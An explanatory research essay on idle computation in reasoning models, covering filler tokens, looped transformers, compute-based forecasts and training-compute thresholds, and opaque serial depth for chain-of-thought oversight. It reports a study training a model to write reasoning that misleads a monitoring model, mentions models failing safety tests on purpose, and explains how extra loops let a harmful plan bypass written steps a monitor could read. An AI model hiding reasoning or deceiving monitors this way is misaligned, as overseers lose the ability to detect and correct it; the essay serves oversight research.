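An intervention can show whether the model uses a step, but later reasoning can hide the effect by correcting for it. At 90 points where the 1.5B model had a correct answer, Zhou, Rong and Lin inserted a sentence claiming that the earlier work contained an error and giving a wrong answer. The model was right only 32.2% of the time when forced to answer immediately, but 93.6% when allowed to continue, compared with 94.4% without the false correction. Someone who looked only at the final answers would have concluded that the inserted sentence had no effect, when in fact the model had used the continued reasoning to recover from it.

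*Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) studies quantized models, whose numbers are stored with less precision. It tests whether their hesitation helps by making 50 words and phrases such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "maybe" less likely. This shortened their reasoning by 12–23%, and accuracy stayed the same or improved. Penalizing random tokens instead had almost no effect. Some of the hesitation was therefore not improving the models' accuracy.

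This is stronger evidence than a correlation between hesitant text and errors. In *Know When to Stop* (2026), for example, the strongest textual sign of overthinking was more than four times as common in incorrect solutions, but a hard problem could cause both the sign and the error.

Text can also misdescribe a model's reasoning and still be necessary for it. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) rewarded Qwen3-235B for answering math problems correctly while writing reasoning that would mislead another model. It learned to state the correct answer early, write a cue such as "wait", and then argue for a wrong answer. The trained model relied on the cue to go back to its first answer.

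In another of their experiments, the model answered two questions in a row, and a monitor penalized any reasoning about the second question in the text written for the first. That text ended up with no useful content. Deleting it lowered accuracy on the second question from 96.5% to 94.4%, but replacing it with one random token restored the accuracy. The model needed some text in that position, regardless of what it said. An investigator should therefore try replacing a passage as well as deleting it.

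### Reasoning that repeats itself

Some reasoning is idle because the model keeps repeating itself. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted a response as repetitive if the same 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times. These loops are in the text and are unrelated to looped models. They sampled 20 responses to each AIME problem at several temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses tokens, and at zero it always picks the most likely one.

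At temperature zero, 76% of responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's outputs were repetitive, compared with 37% for the 32-billion-parameter version. The rate was 30% for OpenThinker3-1.5B and 4% for QwQ-32B, the model whose outputs OpenThinker3 was trained on. OpenThinker3's rate was 51% on the hardest problems and 13% on the easiest.

Pipis and colleagues argue that imperfect learning is a main cause. Suppose the training text makes progress 70% of the time and restates a known fact 30% of the time. If the model can't tell the right next step from four wrong ones, it spreads the 70% over all five, giving each 14%. Restating the fact, at 30%, is now the most likely choice, so the model makes it every time at temperature zero. The team found this behavior in small transformers that had to find a path through a graph, and also found that a model tends to repeat a mistake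 whenever it returns to a similar choice.

Raising the temperature mostly stops the repetition, but it doesn't teach the model which step is right. The OpenThinker3 models still wrote much longer responses than QwQ-32B at high temperatures. A response can therefore pass a test for repeated text and still contain many unproductive steps.

### The deep-thinking ratio

A long response can contain many tokens that need little computation. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, propose counting the tokens whose predictions settle only in the last layers. They apply the logit lens to every layer and measure how far the layer's prediction p is from the final prediction q with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

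D = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

H is the entropy of a prediction, a measure of its uncertainty. Measured in bits, D ranges from 0 when the predictions are identical to 1 when they have no tokens in common. A token's settling depth is the first layer at which D is 0.5 or less. A deep-thinking token is one that settles in roughly the last 15% of the network. The deep-thinking ratio is the share of such tokens in the response.

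For example, take a model with seven layers. Since 0.85 × 7 = 5.95, layers 6 and 7 count as deep. Suppose that four tokens have these values of D:

| Token | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 | Layer 7 | Settling depth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| so | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 2 |
| the | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 3 |
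| total | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 3 |
| 13 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 6 |

Only "13" is a deep-thinking token, so the ratio is 1/4. The word "total" counts as settled at layer 3, even though its prediction later moves away and then returns. Under a decision iteration, it would count as settled only after its last change. The threshold is also loose. If a layer gives two candidate tokens 30% and 70%, and the final layer gives them 90% and 10%, D is only 0.30, even though the two layers have different top tokens.

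In GPT-OSS 120B, words such as "and" and "is" often settled early, while results after an equals sign settled late. Chen and colleagues tested eight model settings on four math and science benchmarks, with 25 responses per question. They sorted the responses into five groups by deep-thinking ratio and correlated each group's average ratio with its accuracy. The correlation averaged 0.687 over the 32 combinations of model setting and benchmark, compared with 0.605 for self-certainty, the best of the confidence measures. For response length, the average was −0.594, so longer responses tended to be less accurate.

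The ratio predicts accuracy better than length does, but the correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Each is based on only five points, so it must exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant on its own, and only 12 of the 32 do. A rule that preferred shorter responses would have a correlation of 0.594, only slightly lower than the ratio's. Differences between questions may also explain some of the relationship, if easy questions tend to get short answers with a high ratio.

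Choosing among responses to the same question avoids that problem. Chen and colleagues sampled 48 responses per question, kept the half with the highest ratios, and took a majority vote. With GPT-OSS 120B on AIME 2025, this scored 94.7%, compared with 92.7% for a vote over all 48, and used about half the tokens. They calculated the ratio from only the first 50 tokens of each response, and using more tokens didn't improve the results. Fifty tokens contain little of the solution, so the ratio may reflect a promising start rather than the total amount of useful work. The experiment also doesn't show that the late layers were necessary, because it never removed them.

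### Replace the reasoning with filler

If dots can replace a chain of thought, the model needs the extra computation but not the words. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that dots can be enough. They trained small four-layer transformers on a task called 3SUM, where the model must decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero in every digit, ignoring carries. For example, 15, 75 and 20 qualify because 1 + 7 + 2 and 5 + 5 + 0 both end in zero. On lists of 12 items, models that answered immediately got 66% right, which is close to guessing. Models that had dots before the answer got 100%.

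The dots help because every pair of items can be added separately. One layer can use each dot to add a different pair, and the next can search for a third item that completes the sum. But the models learned to use the dots this way only when their training data included written solutions that listed the pair sums. Without those solutions, accuracy stayed around 71%. Written solutions in which each step depended on earlier results didn't help the models use the dots.

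At that time, commercial models such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, found that this had changed. Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer 907 fairly easy competition problems immediately, and its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 51.0% when the prompt included the numbers from 1 to 300 after the problem. Latin placeholder text and showing the problem five times worked equally well. On generated arithmetic problems, accuracy rose from 46.8% to 58.7% with numbers up to 100, but only to 55.5% with numbers up to 1,000.

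Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 more recent models with the numbers from 1 to 100. These are some of their results:

| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7% | 91.7% | 65.7% | 72.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 100.0% |
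| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% | 13.4% | 42.2% | 39.2% |

The researchers couldn't insert the filler directly into the answers of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, and they warn that selection effects may distort the results for those models. The type of filler also matters. On multiplication, lists of animals or colors reduced Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy to nearly zero because the model stopped giving short answers. Small models can also benefit from filler. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to 12.4 points on multiple-choice questions, with smaller gains in more capable models.

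Filler tokens may improve a model's performance without the model using them to work on the problem. Baherwani and colleagues blocked Qwen3-235B's filler tokens from attending to the question, and the gain remained in one multiplication test. The filler may have helped by changing token positions or shifting attention.

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) provides much better evidence of computation in the filler. On short systems of equations, dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31.1% to 61.0%. In a simpler task, the model had to recall a number, such as the age at which Mozart died, and add another number to it. For pairs of questions with different facts, the team copied the cached keys and values for the dots from the first question's run into the second's. The first question's answer rose from about 96th place to 11th in the second run's predictions, and the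 model gave that answer 13% of the time. The dots therefore held information about the particular problem, and the model's answer depended on it.

### Why filler adds width and not depth

Filler gives a model more positions to compute at, but each position has the same number of layers. The dots are known in advance, so the model can process them all at once. A later dot can use what an earlier one computed, but only in a higher layer. In a model with 60 layers, 100 dots add 6,000 layer applications, but the longest chain of computation is still 60 layers. If the model instead writes 100 tokens of its own, each one goes back in at the first layer, so the chain can be about 6,000 layers long.

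Brauer and colleagues found that Kimi K2.5's accuracy on the equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2% when it wrote 25 dots before answering. Even though the model wrote these dots itself, they couldn't pass an intermediate result back to the first layer, because it writes a dot whatever it has computed. Pfau and colleagues give the theoretical version of this argument: a transformer with a fixed number of layers and any polynomial number of filler tokens still can't solve problems outside TC⁰, the class that circuits of fixed depth can solve.

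Extra width could help with equations that require several steps in order because the chain in this test had only a few steps, which fit easily into DeepSeek V3's existing layers. Using the logit lens, Brauer and colleagues saw the intermediate values appear in the same order of layers with and without dots. The dots spread this computation over more positions. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the token that stated it. They made this comparison on only one task, but the result fits the theory.

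Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of Greenblatt's competition problems with up to 12,000 tokens of written reasoning, about 45 points more than when it answered immediately. Filler added only about 6 points, which gives an idea of how much width alone can do.

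## What a loop is worth, and what that does to compute-based forecasts

Loops, filler and written reasoning all take computation, but the same amount of computation can bring very different gains. Many forecasts of AI progress start from the total number of arithmetic operations that developers use to train a model. To apply such a forecast to looped models, a forecaster needs to know how much running the same layers again helps compared with adding new ones.

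### The exchange rate between loops and layers

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured this rate by training 116 small models with 1, 2, 4 or 8 loops. Every model applies 20 layers to each token. The one-loop models are ordinary models with 20 distinct layers. The others have two layers before the loop, two after it, and a block of 8, 4 or 2 layers that runs 2, 4 or 8 times. At the same width, all four designs need nearly the same computation per token, but those with 2, 4 and 8 loops have about 61%, 41% and 31% as many parameters as the ordinary one. The researchers measured validation loss, the error in predicting text that was not in the training data, at six compute budgets from 4.64 × 10¹⁷ to 2.15 × 10¹⁹ operations.

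They then fitted one formula to all the runs:

L = E + A(N₁ + r^φ · N₂)^(−α) + B · D^(−β)

L is the loss, N₁ the number of parameters that run once, N₂ the number in the repeated block, r the number of loops, and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The fitted constants A, B, α and β describe how the loss falls as parameters and data increase. The model's effective number of parameters is N₁ + r^φ · N₂.

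The recurrence-equivalence exponent is φ. If φ were 1, running a block four times would be as good as having four different blocks, and if it were 0, the three extra runs would add nothing. The best fit was 0.46 (95% interval 0.41 to 0.53), so doubling the loops doubles the block's computation but multiplies its effective parameters by only 2^0.46, or about 1.38.

| Loops | Block's computation | Block's effective parameters | Effective parameters per unit of computation |
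| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 1.38 | 69% |
| 4 | 4 | 1.89 | 47% |
| 8 | 8 | 2.60 | 33% |

Schwethelm and colleagues summarize their result as each loop being worth roughly half a new block, which is the average at four loops. The second loop adds 0.38 of a block and the eighth only about 0.15.

Their main example starts from an ordinary model with 20 layers and a billion parameters, or 50 million per layer. The four-loop version has 2 + 4 + 2 = 8 distinct layers. These contain 400 million parameters, or about 410 million with the matrix that brings in the prompt at every loop. Its effective size is

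(4 + 4^0.46 × 4) × 50 million ≈ 580 million

The looped model still runs 20 layers on every token, so training it takes as much compute as training the billion-parameter model. The extra loops help as much as 170 million more parameters would, but use as much compute as 590 million more.

The measured losses lead to a similar estimate. At the largest budget, the best four-loop model had a loss of 2.362, against 2.311 for the best ordinary model. According to the curve the team fitted to the ordinary models alone, cutting their compute to about 60% would raise their loss by the same amount. The team also trained one ordinary and one four-loop model with about 20 times the largest budget. Their losses differed by 0.061, within the range of 0.05 to 0.08 from the smaller runs, so the penalty doesn't seem to shrink with scale, at least up to that size.

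The exponent also depends on the training method and the design. Schwethelm and colleagues tried sending the training signal back through only the last half of the loops, much as Geiping and colleagues did with Huginn. This cut the computation per token by about 30%, and they used the saved computation to train on more text. The extra text lowered the loss, but each loop became less useful, with φ falling from 0.45 to 0.38. (The starting value is 0.45 because this comparison left out the two largest budgets.)

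Hyperconnections worked better, lowering the loss and raising φ to 0.65. They carry two parallel residual streams from loop to loop and learn how to mix them. The team didn't make a similar change to the ordinary models, so some of the rise in φ may not be specific to looping.

### Why other comparisons favor loops

Prairie and colleagues used their Parcae models to test whether extra training compute should go into more loops or more tokens when the number of parameters is fixed. At 140 and 370 million parameters, it was best to increase both. The best number of loops grew as compute to the power 0.40, and the best number of tokens as compute to the power 0.78. With ten times the compute, a developer should therefore use about 2.5 times as many loops and 6 times as many tokens. These multiply to more than ten because only the middle third of the layers repeats, so doubling the loops less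 than doubles the compute.

Loops helped only when there was enough compute. With 140 million parameters and 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, the best looped model scored 9.0 on Core, a collection of language benchmarks, while a model without loops that used the same compute to train on more text scored 10.5. With 64 × 10¹⁸ operations, the looped model scored higher, 16.2 to 15.0.

This result is compatible with an exponent of 0.46, because Prairie and colleagues kept the size of the ordinary models fixed. A small model already trained on a great deal of text gains little from more, so loops become the better way to use extra compute. Schwethelm and colleagues let the ordinary model have more layers, and it did better. The fixed-parameter comparison is relevant to a phone with little memory. The comparison at equal compute is usually better for forecasting what the largest developers can do, because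 they can afford more memory.

Running more loops with the same parameters also takes more computation and memory. For a model with 1.1 billion parameters, Schwethelm and colleagues calculate that eight loops take 6.4 times as much computation per token as one. The attention cache also grows, so an 80-gigabyte processor could handle only 16 conversations of 4,000 tokens at once, compared with 105 for the ordinary model.

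*Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that looping can outperform ordinary layers even with equal training compute. The looped model has 20 billion parameters, uses 2 billion of them for each token, and runs each layer twice before the next. After about 600 billion tokens of training, it overtook an ordinary 30-billion-parameter model and stayed ahead.

"Equal cost" here means equal training time. The looped model stores fewer layers, so it needs less memory during training, and the team used the freed memory to train more efficiently with larger batches. They used the time saved to train a larger model, which does about 1.42 times as many operations in its layers as the ordinary one. This helps a developer who pays for processors by the hour, but it doesn't show that loops are better per operation, the unit most compute forecasts use. Gao and colleagues also tried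 higher loop counts, and found that the benefit of looping relative to adding layers was largest at two loops.

### What validation loss leaves out

Validation loss is an average over every token in ordinary text, so it may change little even when a model improves greatly on a few difficult tokens. Suppose 2% of tokens need several dependent steps, and looping raises the probability of the right token from 50% to 82% on each. The loss on those tokens falls by 0.5, but the average loss falls by only 0.01, less than the 0.03 to 0.06 by which two-loop models trailed ordinary ones. Yet if a solution depends on three such tokens, its chance of being correct rises from 12.5% to 55%.

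Schwethelm and colleagues tested this possibility by fitting the exponent separately to several kinds of benchmark. It was 0.58 for factual recall and 0.71 for reading comprehension. For math word problems and simple reasoning puzzles, results varied no more between designs than between repeated training runs of the same design, so they couldn't estimate an exponent. They also cite earlier work by Saunshi and colleagues, in which looped models trailed ordinary ones on loss and recall at equal compute but matched or beat them on reasoning. An exponent of 0.46 may therefore be too low for reasoning, but the evidence comes from models too small to settle the question.

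Loss also leaves out what a model learns after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, and the article gives loss figures for both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. A Japanese summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists some of them next to scores on a capability index:

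| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly the same | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly the same | 140 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. A forecaster who estimates loss from the number of loops, and then capability from loss, can make an error at either step.

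### From compute to a forecast

A simple compute-based forecast has three steps. The forecaster estimates how many operations developers will be able to afford, multiplies that number by the expected improvement in algorithms, and uses past models to convert the product into a score. If some of the computation is idle, we can write the relation as

score = k + m · log₁₀(u · a · C)

Here C is the number of training operations, a is the efficiency of the algorithms relative to a base year, u is the useful share of the computation, and k and m come from fitting past scores. Treating u as a single number is a simplification, because the useful share varies between prompts.

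The logarithm of a product is a sum, so this is the same as

score = (k + m · log₁₀ u) + m · log₁₀(a · C)

If u is the same for every model, it only shifts the constant, which the forecaster has already fitted to real scores. The forecast is then correct even if nobody knows how much computation is idle. Discounting the forecast for idle computation would correct for it twice.

For example, suppose a model trained with 10²⁵ operations scores 50, each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points, and half of the computation is idle. The forecaster wants to predict the score of a model trained two years later with 10²⁶ operations. For simplicity, algorithms don't improve except where noted in the table.

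| Assumption about the new model | Growth in useful compute | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half of its computation is still idle | 10 times | 60.0 |
| The same, but the forecaster discounts only the new model | 5 times | 57.0 (a mistake) |
| Four loops replace most of its separate layers | 5.8 times | 57.6 |
| Better training cuts the idle share to a quarter | 15 times | 61.8 |
| It runs four times its trained number of loops, and the forecaster counts them all as useful | 40 times | 66.0 (a mistake) |

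The third row uses the ratio of 580 million to one billion from the example by Schwethelm and colleagues. This ratio lowers the forecast by 2.4 points, about six months of progress at this rate. If later models also use four loops, scores grow as fast as before, so the delay happens only once. The slope changes only if developers keep adding loops. In a model that repeats every layer, each doubling of compute through loops would count as only 0.46 of a doubling in effective parameters. If all growth in compute came from adding loops this way, the slope would fall by more than half.

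The 2.4-point estimate is probably pessimistic. Few developers would loop their models if the only effect were a lower score. Those who do may want to save memory, or may have found that loops help with tasks that validation loss underweights. Koi-4B, for instance, scored 11 index points higher with four loops than with one, while writing shorter answers.

The last row is a mistake because loops beyond the trained range add very little in general language models. Prairie and colleagues found that loss followed

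L(T) = L∞ + Z · e^(−zT/μ)

where T is the number of loops at inference, μ is the average number in training, L∞ is the lowest loss the model can reach by looping, and Z and z are fitted numbers. Suppose that running μ loops removes 95% of the loss that looping can remove. Running 2μ loops then removes 99.75%, so the second half of the computation provides less than 5% of the benefit. In their tests, the gains levelled off near μ. A forecaster can't assume that a model trained with four loops will keep improving at 16 just because the hardware can run them.

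### What recent trends already include

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, six times as fast as the price of computation. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

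Removing idle computation could explain part of this fall, though probably a small part, along with better training, smaller models and competition between companies. Boppana and colleagues could remove 68% of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning tokens on easy questions with little loss of accuracy. If cost were proportional to tokens, those answers would be about three times cheaper, equivalent to roughly five months of the 13-fold trend. A developer can remove those tokens only once.

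A forecaster who extends the price trend has already counted past savings of this kind and assumes that similar savings will continue. That may be too optimistic for any single score. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a newly reached score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up, so some of the early fall may come from shrinking premiums rather than reduced computation.

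Trends can also steepen when developers find a better way to use computation. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a running thread that began that year, discusses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The index's top score began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. This change came from OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's had a similar one in late 2025. Some people attribute the later change to coding agents that speed up AI research, but nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic simply adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI did.

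These explanations lead to different forecasts. If each company gets one lasting increase in slope from reasoning training, its new slope is the best guide to the next few years. If AI agents are speeding up research, the slope may keep rising. Either way, a forecaster who extended the trend from before mid-2024 would have predicted scores that were too low, even with a perfect estimate of training compute.

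The evaluation organization METR measures progress by time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Longer time horizons are similarly ambiguous, because a newer model may complete longer tasks by using each step better, by running more steps, or both. Comparing models at several levels of inference spending would help separate these causes. A new model that does better at the same spending is more efficient. If it does better only at higher spending, the forecaster also has to predict how much users will pay.

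### Thresholds stated in training operations

Some laws and proposals use the number of operations used to train a model to decide whether it needs oversight. Recent disclosures from Anthropic show that this number can be a poor measure of capability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that some of these models advanced the frontier, and that much of the recent improvement came from better algorithms, not just more compute.

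Anthropic described 10²⁶ operations as a starting point for regulation when it supported SB 53, a California law on large AI developers. McCandlish said that a threshold that high could miss capable models, and that the company has recommended 10²⁵ instead since June 2026.

A threshold of this kind counts every operation, useful or not. By the exchange rate above, a four-loop model that reaches 10²⁶ operations would predict text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 5.8 × 10²⁵. The law would then cover the looped model at a lower level of ability than the ordinary one.

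The count also depends on how the developer trains the loops. Suppose a looped model takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to train. Sending the training signal back through only half of the loops would cut the total by about 30%, to 0.84 × 10²⁶, which is below the threshold. The exponents that Schwethelm and colleagues measured imply that the four-loop design would lose only about 6% of its effective parameters.

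These conversions apply results from small models to far larger ones. The largest pair of models that Schwethelm and colleagues trained used about 4 × 10²⁰ operations each, and a threshold of 10²⁶ is 250,000 times as high. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements to algorithms help little in small training runs but a great deal in large ones. In an invented example, a design that is 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations becomes 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. Loops might likewise become more valuable with scale, or they might become less valuable.

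Training totals also leave out computation at inference. A company can release a model below the threshold and later run it with more loops or longer chains of thought. Running more loops than the model was trained to use is unlikely to help much, but longer reasoning can help up to a point.

International agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters have a similar problem. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) raises it for Plan A, a proposal in which developers could safely publish their algorithms because inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less than 10²⁶ operations, clusters too small for the inspectors to monitor may soon be large enough to exploit those algorithms. Vladimir Nesov replies that Anthropic's statement covers most of its models, so the strongest may have used more. He gives an example in which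 Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, so matching that model would still take 10²⁶. Both inputs are guesses, but the example shows that inspectors need to know how much compute the dangerous capabilities require, not just how much a typical new model used.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed pretraining loss as a shared measure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR staff member who considers it much better than compute alone, because efficiency gains seem to account for a large part of the acceleration in AI research. Loss would give the same score to a looped model and an ordinary one that predict text equally well, regardless of how many operations each took. But it would rank GPT-4.5 above o3, so a regulator would still need to test capabilities directly.

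### Waste or slack

Suppose removal tests find that half of a model's computation is idle. One forecaster might see this as waste and conclude that adding depth will achieve less than the extra compute suggests, while another might see it as spare capacity that better training could quickly put to use.

The falling returns from loops support the view that some of the extra computation is wasted. With an exponent of 0.46, each new loop adds less than the one before, and Parcae models gain almost nothing beyond their trained depth. Some waste also seems unavoidable. If a model can recall a fact immediately, no training method will make another thousand tokens of reasoning improve the answer. But waste lowers a forecast based on past scores only if the wasted share of computation grows, for example because developers keep adding loops or let models write longer chains of thought on easy questions.

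The change in φ with hyperconnections supports the slack reading. A φ of 0.65 would raise the effective size of the 410-million-parameter model from 580 to about 690 million, with almost no extra training compute. If φ rose to 1, the model would be as good as the billion-parameter one. The largest possible gain is therefore a factor of about 1.7 in effective parameters, unless loops can be better than separate layers, which Schwethelm and colleagues did not observe. In the worked forecast, that gain is worth 2.4 points, which is useful but not large.

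Slack may be larger in abilities that loss doesn't measure. GPT-4o and o1 had about the same pretraining loss, but o1 scored 15.5 points higher on the capability index. Part of that gain seems to come from training that made use of existing capacity, and part came from extra computation at inference, because o1 writes a long chain of thought before it answers. The results for the three Claude Sonnet models are similarly ambiguous, because the published scores don't show how much computation each model used per answer.

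The two readings also imply different timing. If idle computation is waste, progress slows gradually as developers add depth that does little, but if it is slack, a new training method could improve existing models within weeks. That method would need little new compute, so thresholds on training compute would give no warning. Safety plans that rely on compute totals should therefore account for even a modest chance of slack.

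### Data that would separate them

The most direct experiment would be to train several copies of one looped model, varying only how often training uses the later loops. If more training makes the later loops more useful, they were slack. If they still add little after much more training, it becomes more likely that they are waste. Koi-4B would suit this test because its fourth loop got much less training than its second.

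A version of this experiment that needs less compute would start from a finished model with idle late loops and train it a little further, perhaps with 1% of the original compute. A second copy would get the same data and training compute but would use only the early loops. If the first copy improved more, and lost that advantage when the experimenter removed its late loops, the extra training had made those loops useful. The test should include tasks outside the new training data, where the loops in Shapiro's retrofitted model hurt performance.

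Researchers also need to measure a recurrence-equivalence exponent for reasoning. They would have to compare looped and ordinary models that use equal numbers of operations and are large enough to solve reasoning problems reliably, with several training runs of each design. Measuring the exponent at several scales would show whether forecasters can apply the small-model value to frontier training runs.

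The most useful figure for existing trends would be the idle share in successive generations of models, measured with the same removal tests on the same questions. If that share is stable, forecasts based on past scores need no correction. Developers could help by publishing separate operation counts for pretraining and reinforcement learning, along with scores at several loop counts and token budgets. The loss curves from OpenAI and Anthropic contain none of these figures.

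## What idle or unread depth means for oversight

Many developers oversee their models by monitoring the chain of thought, usually with a second model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Actions alone often leave this unclear. For example, a model that does badly on a safety test may lack the ability or be failing on purpose, and sometimes only its reasoning shows which.

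Reading a model's reasoning works as oversight partly because, in an ordinary transformer, a chain of dependent steps too long for one forward pass has to go through written text.

Suppose a harmful plan takes 12 dependent steps, and a model can do at most 4 of them in one forward pass. The model needs three passes, so it has to write down at least two intermediate results, each of which gives a monitor a chance to notice the plan. If the developer runs the layers twice per pass, the model may manage 8 steps per pass and write down only one result. If the layers run three times, it may write down no intermediate results before it acts.

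Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) argue in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that many of the actions overseers fear most, such as secretly running an unauthorized copy of a model on its developer's computers, seem to need long chains of serial reasoning. They accept that a model can do some harm without much of it.

### A limit on unread computation

Opaque serial depth is the longest chain of computation a model can do without passing through readable text. To calculate it, Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat a whole run of the model, including every token it writes, as one large circuit of simple operations. They mark the points that people can read, such as the prompt and each written token, and look for the longest path between them:

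opaque serial depth = the largest value of Depth(f_u) over all readable points u

Depth(f) = the smallest possible value, over circuits that compute f, of the circuit's longest path

Here f_u is the function that produces u from earlier readable points. The circuits must also be of reasonable size, because a gigantic lookup table could replace a long computation with a shallow one.

This definition doesn't depend on how engineers divide a model into layers. However, finding the shallowest circuit for a real model is probably intractable, so researchers count the steps in a circuit they already know. The result is an upper bound, and the true depth may be lower. For Google's Gemma 3 models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated these bounds by hand:

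| Model | Bound for T tokens | Bound at the longest allowed input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

Doubling the length of the input adds only 8 steps to the smallest model and 20 to the largest. The steps themselves are tiny. Gemma 3 1B has 1,152 numbers in each token's vector, and adding 1,152 numbers in pairs takes 11 rounds, so a depth of 4,490 is nowhere near 4,490 steps of reasoning. The bounds are more useful for comparing designs:

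| Design | Longest unread chain |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary transformer | one pass through the layers |
| Whole stack looped k times | k passes |
| Loops that share one attention cache | grows with the number of tokens |
| Final state fed back in place of a written token | one pass for every reasoning step |
| Memory that stores internal states between conversations | no fixed limit |

The third row shows how a small engineering choice can matter more than the number of loops. Normally, each loop reads only the keys and values that earlier tokens stored at the same loop. If the loops share one cache, a new token's first loop can continue the chain from what an earlier token stored in its last loop. Ouro 1.4B runs 24 layers four times, so its longest unread chain is normally 96 layers. Sharing the cache by keeping only the last loop's entries barely changed Ouro's score on word problems, but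 it could let each new token add up to 72 layers to the chain, or about 72,000 over a 1,000-token answer. That is about 750 times the normal limit, although Ouro wasn't trained to reason this way and may not do so.

### Which text counts as readable

Brown-Cohen and colleagues let the user decide which points in the circuit are readable. Sheffield and colleagues, who wrote their paper at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, propose a rule that a developer can apply before training a model. They call the resulting measure NLS depth, for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated depth. A point in the computation counts as readable only if it meets these conditions:

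- Pretraining taught the model to produce material there that people understand, such as text, code or images.
- Almost every token the model can produce there got its meaning from that pretraining, or has a meaning that people assigned to it, such as "end of text".
- The developer has not changed the model to treat those tokens as another kind of data, such as a code for its internal states.
- Training never sent a signal back through the tokens as though they were adjustable numbers.

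A model that reasons in newly invented tokens fails the second condition, even if it writes them one at a time. A model that blends several tokens into one vector fails too, because no such blend appeared in pretraining. The condition allows ordinary reinforcement learning even if it garbles the text, so low NLS depth doesn't guarantee that anyone can understand the reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because a developer can't know before training whether the text will stay clear.

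Sheffield and colleagues also count steps differently. They count any operation on two 32-bit numbers as one step, so several small operations can merge into one. This gives a bound of 1,954 for Gemma 3 1B, less than half of the 4,490 that Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated for the same model. Figures from the two methods are not comparable. Sheffield and colleagues recommend reporting a secret model's depth as a multiple of a public model's, using the same method for both.

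For a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of d numbers and an input of S tokens, they give the approximation

NLS depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

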